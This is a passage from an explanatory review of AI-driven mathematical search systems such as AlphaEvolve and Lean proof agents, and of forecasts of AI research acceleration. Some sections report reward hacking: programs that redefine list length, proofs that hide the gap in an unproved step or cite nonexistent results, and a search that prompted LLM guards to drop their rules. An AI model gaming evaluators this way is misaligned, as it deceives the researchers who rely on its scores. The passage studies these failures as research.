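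In at least one case, a correct evaluator revealed a mistake by the researchers. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly when a certain inequality about polynomials holds, and they ran AlphaEvolve to confirm it. The results showed that the inequality holds slightly more widely. They had overlooked a consequence of requiring the polynomial's roots to add up to zero. They conjectured two corrected inequalities, and another mathematician later proved both.

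### What expert advice added

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it. They base this on experience, not a controlled experiment, but for some problems they give results with and without advice. One task was to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s whose running sum along any progression $d, 2d, 3d, \dots$ stays between −2 and 2. Without advice, progress slowed at a length of 200. The team then suggested sequences where the value at position $mn$ is the product of the values at $m$ and $n$, and the search reached 380 in the same time. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms.

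A difference basis is a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to $n$. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the known bound of 2.6571 for these sets by itself, but it reached 2.6390 after the team gave it working code for a classical construction. Advice also helped with the problem of choosing as many points as possible on a 64 by 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. An earlier team had found 110 points and spent months looking for 112. AlphaEvolve found 112 in a few days after the researchers told it that the best sets are probably almost symmetric, with most points near the edges.

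In one problem, AlphaEvolve found much better constructions when people told it only how good an answer was possible. People can give this kind of help only when they already know how good the answer can be.

AlphaEvolve did not match some known results. On a problem comparing the sums and differences of a set's members, it reached a bound of about 1.21 without hints, below the 1.2715 that mathematicians already had from a construction in many dimensions. It also found no counterexamples to several famous conjectures, but those conjectures may be true. Georgiev and colleagues think the system is good at combining standard ideas that nobody had found time to combine, and probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

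### How mathematicians arrive at an objective

AlphaEvolve's own developers were on hand for the work on the 67 problems. Bäuerle and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, studied 11 outside mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own research for three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments, an average of about 210 each, and published several papers on their findings.

The number is so high partly because people rarely got the objective right the first time. One participant's log for a single problem starts with many short runs, each with a revised setup, followed by runs lasting several days. Bäuerle and colleagues call this process "intentmaking", because users work out what they want by seeing what the system does with their first attempt.

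Earlier work with in-house experts had revealed two common difficulties. First, a sensible mathematical request may not suit the system. The paper's example is a request for a new lower bound on the number of spheres that can touch a central one in 24 dimensions. This example is odd because mathematicians have already proved that the maximum is 196,560. The experts found that such problems went better as a time-limited search that improves both the points and the search method. They took many months to learn what worked.

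The second difficulty is what Bäuerle and colleagues call meaningless progress, where the score rises but the mathematics doesn't advance. Some gains are due to chance, while others occur because a program returns an unexpected kind of object that the evaluator misreads. One participant found a program that had redefined what the length of a list means. Another said that an experiment that seemed to be going well was often cheating.

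Even an accurate score can be hard to design. One participant wanted to find a small number of hyperplanes, or flat cuts, that together slice every edge of a high-dimensional shape. Counting the hyperplanes in complete solutions does not measure whether an incomplete attempt is getting closer. The participant proposed rewarding the number of edges cut, but warned that slicing 99 per cent of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested partial credit with a heavy penalty for each missed edge. Choosing a score took knowledge of both the mathematics and the search.

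### A simulator and 26 measurements

Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, describes the human work behind one evaluator in unusual detail. The subject is singularities, points where a curve or surface is not smooth. The curve $y^2 = x^3 + x^2$, for example, crosses itself at the origin. Substituting $y = xt$ gives

$$x^2(t^2 - x - 1) = 0.$$

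Apart from the factor $x^2$, this leaves the smooth parabola $x = t^2 - 1$. The two branches that crossed at the origin now pass through separate points, at $t = 1$ and $t = -1$. Geometers call this step a blow-up.

Harder singularities need many blow-ups, and mathematicians want to prove that the process always ends. One way is to find a ranking function, which gives each singularity a rank that falls as the process continues. Ranks that are lists of non-negative whole numbers in dictionary order can't fall forever. Such functions exist for ordinary numbers. In characteristic $p$, a kind of arithmetic where adding 1 to itself $p$ times gives zero, the problem was still open in four or more dimensions when Bérczi wrote, and the usual ranks sometimes stall or even rise. Bérczi therefore looked for a function whose ranks may stall for a limited number of steps but must then fall.

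AlphaEvolve wrote only the ranking function. Bérczi supplied everything else:

- a test set of 71 singularities in dimension 4 and characteristic 3, chosen because they cause known methods to fail;
- a fixed rule for where to perform the next blow-up;
- a list of 26 numerical measurements of a singularity, some of them quick approximations, which were the only information the ranking function received;
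- the penalties, tie-breaking rules and stopping conditions.

The project took about eleven experiments, each lasting three hours to two days, with repairs in between. In the first few experiments, some ranking functions relied on a measurement that grows as the process goes on, so they partly tracked time instead of the singularity. Bérczi restricted the inputs and added a test that identical measurements always produce identical ranks. Whenever a function passed too easily, Bérczi added harder singularities.

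The first function without any violations gave continuous values. These can fall forever without reaching zero, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so falling values did not prove that the process ends. A second function used whole-number steps and also passed all 71 tests, but a conjecture based on it had a counterexample. Bérczi enlarged the test set to 100, including the counterexamples, and AlphaEvolve found a new function that passes them all.

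The outcome is two conjectures. They cover infinitely many singularities, so 100 chosen examples are limited evidence for them. Bérczi says improving the test set, measurements and scoring took more time than anything else. The 26 measurements also limit the search, much as NASNet's list of operations limits its search. AlphaEvolve could combine the measurements in any way, but if the right ranking function depends on a 27th measurement that can't be computed from the others, the search could not have found it.

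### One checker for every formal statement

All the evaluators so far were written for particular problems, but mathematics also has a general one. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and its compiler checks every step. For a statement $S$ and a proposed proof $p$, the score is

$$f_S(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p \text{ is a valid proof of } S, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

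The same software computes this for every $S$, so people have to supply only the statement and the definitions it uses.

People can still get the formal statement wrong. Suppose someone means to say that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$ but leaves out "positive". Since $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$, the resulting statement is false, and Lean would accept a very short disproof that has no bearing on the intended theorem.

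Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested this approach on open problems. Their system takes a Lean file containing a theorem with a placeholder instead of a proof. As in AlphaEvolve, markers show which parts the language model may change. A final check confirms that the model hasn't altered the theorem. The most elaborate version runs an evolutionary search over unfinished proofs and can call AlphaProof, an earlier system trained to prove theorems in Lean.

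They ran it on 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, which an open-source project had already translated into Lean. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The success rate is only 2.5 per cent, but nobody had to write a new evaluator for any of the problems.

The team then gave the nine solved problems to a much simpler agent, which runs several copies of a language model that don't communicate. Each copy edits its proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again, leaving notes for its next attempt. This agent also solved all nine, though it cost more on the harder ones. The result is consistent with the earlier evidence that elaborate search procedures mostly reduce the number of samples needed. But Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the agents only on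 problems that the elaborate one had solved, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the 353 the simple agent would have solved.

After each success, experts still had to check that the Lean statement matched the original question. Two questions used the word "density", which can mean several things. The agent first proved both results using natural density, which is the limit, as $N$ grows, of the share of whole numbers up to $N$ that belong to a set. This limit may not exist. The team then changed one statement to use lower density and the other to use upper density, both of which always exist, and the agent solved the corrected versions too.

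The agent proved a version of a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, treating it as a question about real-valued functions. Green then explained that the question was meant to be about complex-valued functions. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample to that version. The team wrote the counterexample up as a formal statement, and the agent proved that it works.

A proof checker can also help evaluate an algorithm. Tsoukalas and colleagues left the step-size schedule of an optimisation method unspecified and asked an agent to prove how fast the method converges. The agent found a new schedule and a proof that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, which improved on the earlier guarantee.

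### Famous problems in Lean

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function $\zeta(s)$, which is closely connected with prime numbers. It says that

$$\zeta(s) = 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; s \in \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \ \text{ or } \ \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

No numerical evaluator could establish the Riemann hypothesis, because $\zeta$ has infinitely many zeros and a test can cover only some of them. A proof checker can verify an argument that covers them all, provided that someone has defined $\zeta$ for complex numbers in its language. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added this definition and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Lean can therefore check any proposed proof of the hypothesis without anyone having to design a score.

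In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company put its results fully into Lean. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the problem at the same time using a programme started by two other mathematicians, also had Lean-verified proofs, so both projects used the same checker.

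### Fields without a general checker

A proof checker works because a proof, unlike a proposed drug or a new material, contains everything needed to judge it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Hongmin Li, 2026) compares what researchers can justifiably claim after a successful evaluation in different kinds of AI-assisted work. The table summarizes part of that comparison.

| Kind of work | What judges a candidate | What a success supports | What it leaves open |
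|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs and algorithms | Proof checkers, program tests | The candidate meets the stated conditions | Whether it explains anything in the physical world |
| Predicted molecules and materials | A model's confidence, some follow-up tests | The model supports the candidate | Whether it works as predicted in an experiment |
| Drug hypotheses | Published research, selected laboratory tests | The candidate looks promising under those conditions | Whether it is a safe and effective treatment |
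| Robot-run laboratories | Measurements of what the robots made | The robots made the target under those conditions | Whether the product is new or ready for use |

Li's paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often such claims go wrong. Its central distinction between passing a test and supporting a broad conclusion is still useful, because it applies in every row.

Research on neural networks has fast, automatic evaluators, but they aren't general in the way Lean is. Each one measures a particular quality on particular data after a fixed amount of training. Short runs can also mislead. Wijaya found that longer training changed the ranking of similar designs. Proofs can establish some properties of a learning algorithm, such as its convergence rate on a class of problems. But to find out whether a new architecture predicts text better at a hundred times the size, researchers still have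 to train it at that size or rely on a test that uses less compute.

### Language models as judges and as authors

Where no program can compute a suitable score, researchers can use a language model to produce one. Tsoukalas and colleagues did this for unfinished proofs. Lean gives these no credit, so an evolutionary search cannot use it to identify promising attempts. Their system instead used a cheaper model to compare attempts for plausibility, clarity and novelty, then turned the comparisons into ratings like those of chess players.

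The team later read the top-rated attempts on a sample of problems the agent had failed to solve. Many had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Telling the agent not to do this didn't stop it. Others cited published results that did not exist. The judge had rated these attempts highly, and they would have counted as solutions if Lean had accepted unproved steps. The simple agent solved the same nine problems without such a judge.

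In one experiment by Georgiev and colleagues, a language model's replies fed directly into the score. AlphaEvolve wrote programs to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a model that knew it. Testing each program took hundreds of calls, so the team used a very cheap model. The search produced programs whose questions led the model to reveal the function. The team stopped this by limiting the replies to yes or no, but many of the answers were wrong. The programs still did better than ones that couldn't ask questions, though they were less reliable than the team had hoped.

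A second experiment used a logic puzzle in which cheap language models played guards who lie or tell the truth according to set rules. AlphaEvolve quickly found a strategy that should have won 110 dollars every time, but it averaged 83 because the models made mistakes on complicated questions. AlphaEvolve then rephrased the questions and eventually found one that told the guards to abandon their rules. The resulting program earned the full 110 dollars without solving the puzzle.

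Models can write the evaluator's code as well as act as the judge. In the interface that Bäuerle and colleagues studied, an assistant turns a user's description into an initial program and an evaluator. Participants with little programming experience found this very helpful, and one said they would have got nowhere if they had needed to write the code. In internal tests, though, both the descriptions and the generated setups were sometimes wrong at first. Asking the assistant to change one function sometimes ruined the rest of the evaluator.

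To catch errors early, users can test the evaluator on a small scale before a full run, and a second model checks it for known kinds of loophole. Bäuerle and colleagues say this second model is effective at spotting common problems, but they base this on experience rather than a measured detection rate. New loopholes still often appeared during the search. Bérczi also had language models draft the simulator and scoring code, then repeatedly checked and corrected it by hand.

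Tsoukalas and colleagues tried a stricter safeguard when they had Gemini translate 492 open questions from an online encyclopedia of number sequences into Lean. Before attempting a question, the agent had to prove that the formal definition produced the first few terms of the sequence. This check can expose a wrong definition, but a model may still mistranslate the conjecture about a correctly defined sequence. People therefore reviewed the results and confirmed 44 proofs of correctly translated conjectures that nobody had proved before.

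## Whether models can frame the problem, and what that means for forecasts

A language model can draft an evaluator or translate a conjecture into Lean, but in those cases someone has already chosen the question. Framing a problem also means deciding how to search, what kinds of answer to consider and what to aim for. Since 2025, several systems have changed the search procedure or the set of candidates during a run.

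### Changing the search procedure during a run

Most code-evolution systems use the same rule throughout a run to choose which earlier programs go into the prompt. In EvoX (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), one of the systems in the earlier comparisons, a language model rewrites this rule when progress stalls. The rule, which the paper calls a search strategy, picks a program to change, some others for inspiration, and one of three kinds of edit: a small refinement, a redesign or an unrestricted change.

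EvoX starts by picking programs at random. After each window of $W$ steps, usually a tenth of the budget, it checks how much the best score has risen. If the rise is below a threshold, GPT-5 writes a new strategy. The prompt includes earlier strategies, how well they did, and statistics about the current programs, such as the number of steps since the last real improvement. The score of a strategy is

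$$J = \frac{(s_{\text{end}} - s_{\text{start}})\,\log(1 + s_{\text{start}})}{\sqrt{W}},$$

where $s_{\text{start}}$ and $s_{\text{end}}$ are the best program scores at the start and end of the window. The logarithm gives more credit for gains from an already high score, since these are usually harder to make.

One task was to write a filter for a noisy signal. The evaluator combined four goals, including smoothness and a short delay. With random selection throughout, the best score stalled at 0.530. EvoX first tried refining only the best program, which didn't help. It then paired programs that were good at different goals, and the score rose by 0.119. Later strategies favoured redesigns and, near the end, small refinements. After 100 steps, EvoX's score was 34 per cent higher than the score with random selection.

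That is a fair test of rewriting the strategy, because both runs started with the same one, but it covers only one task. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues compared EvoX with OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA on eight mathematical tasks. EvoX had the best or joint-best average on seven tasks with Gemini 3.0 Pro and on five with GPT-5. They count six for GPT-5, but OpenEvolve is ahead on one of these by their own averages. Each average covers only three runs, and Oved and colleagues' 40-run experiments showed how unreliable such small samples can be. Some tasks also hardly need a clever strategy. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, random selection alone made substantial progress on the task of moving data between clouds.

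People still wrote the evaluator, the stall threshold, the formula for $J$, the three kinds of edit and the list of statistics. EvoX could favour smooth filters for a while, but it couldn't make smoothness count for more in the final score.

### Changing the set of candidates

*X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) has the model write many programs at once. The model marks several snippets of its code as adjustable and lists alternatives for each, so three snippets with three options each make 27 programs. An ordinary search routine then tests combinations, starting with random ones. It gives each option the highest score of any program that contained it, and favours high-scoring options from then on. When the scores stop rising, it deletes the weaker options and saves the shortened program as a possible example for later prompts. Each round searches a fixed list of options, but the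 model writes a new list every time.

Zhai and colleagues tested the markers on a problem about error-free communication. Each message is a string of five symbols from a ring of 13, and noise can make neighbouring symbols look alike. The task is to find as many messages as possible, no two of which can be confused. The search found more than 9,126 such messages within 11 calls to the model when it used the markers, but needed more than 2,854 calls without them. The largest known set has 9,633 messages.

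The markers reduced the number of calls to the model but did much less to reduce the number of programs the evaluator had to test, which ran into the hundreds of thousands or more. That tradeoff is worthwhile when a test takes a fraction of a second, but it would not be if each test meant training a neural network for five minutes.

X-evolve also found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions in 3 of 5 runs, whereas FunSearch did so in 4 of 140. The markers can't account for all of this improvement, because Zhai and colleagues also used newer models, described the problem in the prompt and added a hint about which entries of a vector to compare. They ran four searches in parallel and regularly restarted the weaker half. Without the restarts, none of five runs found a cap set larger than 496.

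The system raised the lower bound on the cap set capacity from 2.2202 to 2.2203, using the kind of symmetry that Ellenberg had noticed in FunSearch's code. People also supplied the evaluator and the greedy `solve` function. The model could therefore keep changing the scoring functions, but not the kind of object they were used to build.

A model can also look for ideas outside its own memory. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepEvolve, which adds a literature search to code evolution. In each round, one model writes research questions, another searches the web for answers, and a third turns the findings into a short proposal with an outline of the code. A coding agent implements the proposal, often across several files, and a debugging agent fixes the code if it crashes. The program's score then informs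 the next round of questions.

They compared versions with and without the literature search on two of their nine tasks. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Starting program | Code evolution alone | With literature search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.815 |
| Circle packing, average for 26 to 32 circles | 0.389 | 2.735 | 2.981 |

On the molecule task, code evolution alone found its best program in the first generation and never improved on it. The literature search led to methods such as hiding parts of a molecule and training the network to reconstruct them. Most of the very large gain on circle packing came from repairing a starting program that was written for 26 circles and often failed on other numbers of circles. On the other eight tasks, DeepEvolve improved on the starting program by 0.4 to 36 per cent.

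People gave DeepEvolve the problem, the data, the scoring function and the initial program, and set a limit of 30 minutes on one graphics processor. On a task about the stability of mRNA vaccines, new programs often exceeded this limit, which restricted the search.

Other systems search over ideas written in words. *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model proposes a design principle first and writes code only to test it. The search then keeps and combines the principles that led to good code. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this involves a trade-off. A principle leaves out details that may matter, but a search over principles has fewer ways to fit the quirks of the test examples. People still choose the objective and the type of solver in this method. *SeaEvo* (2026) describes a system that evolves written strategies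 alongside programs. This sometimes moved the search from small refinements to a different family of algorithms.

### Choosing the question

None of these systems chose what to optimise. This matters most when the formulation limits the search, as it did for the uncertainty inequality until people widened the class of functions. EvoX would have detected that progress had stalled and written a new search strategy, but that could not have helped while the class of functions stayed the same.

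Choosing questions is also harder to automate because good feedback is slow. EvoX can judge a new strategy after ten steps because the evaluator stays the same. Nobody has an equally quick test of whether a question was worth asking, and if a system can change its own evaluator, a higher score no longer proves that anything has improved. People can still review a model's suggestions, so slow feedback makes it harder for models to learn to choose questions but doesn't rule it out.

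The closest public evidence on who chooses the questions in AI research comes from the companies that build the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts the output of its coding agents into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing results and communicating. Researchers were using agents more in every phase, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' text. OpenAI also states that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

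These figures are directly relevant to framing, but rough. The amount of text understates planning, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. The figures also reflect what researchers chose to delegate, and agents may be capable of more.

### What the laboratories measure

Most of the companies' other measures concern work that somebody has already framed. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) updated the company's estimates of how often agents finish such work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results for tasks that agents completed without human help:

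| Type of task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | | 25% (August to mid-October) |

Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the tasks aren't a random sample of research. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, in which case the rise since March is not purely a gain in ability. Even a 100 per cent success rate would not show whether an agent could have come up with the tasks itself.

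The September report also shows that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. This measure is slightly more relevant to framing, since a person may step in to correct the goal, but it also includes help with ordinary bugs.

Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff working inside the company for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the models' abilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that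 METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

A well-specified task is one that somebody has already framed, so METR's estimate provides little evidence about whether the models can frame problems. It does suggest that research can speed up considerably while people still do most of the framing.

A survey of OpenAI's researchers suggests a gain of similar size. In answer to a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep the coding agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies a speed-up of $1/0.6$, or about 1.7 times. The estimate rests on opinion rather than measurement, but it covers all of the team's work, including any framing that people do.

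### The calculation behind a speed limit

Some forecasts expect far more than a doubling. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, notes that in some economic models, automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. The evidence on human framing suggests an argument against this, with three premises:

1. People will go on framing the problems throughout the period of the forecast.
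2. Framing takes up a substantial share of the time that a project needs today.
3. Faster work elsewhere can't replace framing, so each project will need as much of it as before.

If all three hold, automation speeds up only the rest of the work. Let $h$ be the share of today's time that goes into framing, and suppose AI makes everything else $a$ times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

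$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/a} < \frac{1}{h}.$$

In a hypothetical 100-day project, framing takes 20 days, and coding, experiments and analysis take 80. If AI does the 80 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6. If AI does it a hundred times as fast, the project takes 20.8 days, a speed-up of about 4.8. Framing still takes 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed fivefold.

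Cheng and colleagues use the same arithmetic to estimate that research would go 1.7 times as fast if AI took over only two of the five stages. Thomas Kwa of METR reasons similarly about programming. If the rest of a researcher's work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit, which is a doubling when that other work takes half the time. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

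The calculation also implies that researchers will spend a larger share of their time on framing. In the example, framing grows from 20 per cent of the work to 71 per cent (20 days out of 28) once the rest is ten times as fast. OpenAI similarly expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It adds that computing power also limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

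A fivefold limit would rule out the most extreme forecasts, such as ten years of progress in six months, which needs a twentyfold speed-up. But the limit would still allow five years of progress at today's rate in a single year, so someone who accepts all three premises can expect very fast change.

### How strong the premises are

The experience with AlphaEvolve is evidence that the first premise holds today, but we can't infer from it how long people will keep doing this work.

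The second premise is uncertain because the share $h$ varies so much between projects. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed a few hours at most to set up a mathematical problem. If framing takes 2 per cent of a project, the limit is fiftyfold. In Bérczi's project on singularities, improving the test set, measurements and scoring took the most time. If such work takes half the time, the limit is twofold. The 20 per cent in the example is invented, and a forecast that relies on a particular limit needs a measured share for AI research.

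Counting only the hours spent framing a problem can also be misleading. A few hours may be enough only for someone who has spent years learning which formulations work, and few people have. But if everything else were automated, one expert who needed four hours per problem could frame ten problems in a working week.

The third premise fails when one formulation serves many projects. If it serves $m$ projects, people spend only $h/m$ on each, and the limit rises to $m/h$. In the example, using each formulation four times would raise the limit from fivefold to twentyfold. Lean is an extreme case, since one proof checker serves every formal statement. Dozens of people and hundreds of agents have likewise used the score in autoresearch. But once a search has reached the best score that a formulation allows, more searches add nothing, and somebody has to write a new formulation.

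When searches take little compute, running many of them may also make up for poor framing. A team could try twenty rough formulations instead of thinking hard about one, and keep the best, but this works only if the team can tell which results are good. AlphaEvolve's users already do a little of this when they run many short experiments with revised setups.

The first premise will weaken if models learn to frame problems, even partly. Suppose a model proposes the question, the candidates and the evaluator, and a person can check them in a tenth of the time it now takes to frame the problem. The 20 days in the example become 2, and the limit rises from fivefold to fiftyfold. Models already write lists of options in X-evolve and draft evaluators for AlphaEvolve's users. But flawed evaluators have often looked fine until a search exploited them, and a hurried review would miss more of them.

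### Findings that should change a forecast

Another rise in the success rate on delegated tasks should change a forecast less than one might think, because it raises $a$ but doesn't affect $h$. In the example, a tenfold speed-up of the delegated work already gives an overall speed-up of 3.6, out of a possible 5.

A system that could detect when a problem's formulation is the obstacle and fix it would be a stronger reason to expect faster progress. To test for this ability, researchers could give a system problems with needlessly narrow formulations, let it rewrite the evaluator as well as the program, and use separate code to check whether the results answer the original question. The problems would have to be new, because a model's training data may include how people dealt with the uncertainty inequality.

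An even more informative test would compare research projects proposed by experts with projects proposed by models. The same agents would carry out both sets on the same budget, and researchers who didn't know where each project came from would judge the results. If the models' projects did as well as the experts', that would be strong evidence against the first premise. Evidence that researchers had to step in less often despite giving agents vaguer instructions would also count against it.

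A forecaster should expect slower progress if agents keep getting better at delegated tasks while overall progress stays on its old trend. METR's findings at Anthropic do not fit that pattern. If the pattern appeared elsewhere, records of how researchers spend their time could help explain it. If researchers spent a growing share of their time choosing and specifying problems, and the number of finished projects hardly rose, framing would be the likely bottleneck. If they spent their time waiting for experiments to run, the bottleneck would be computing power, and better framing by models would help only by making each experiment more useful.
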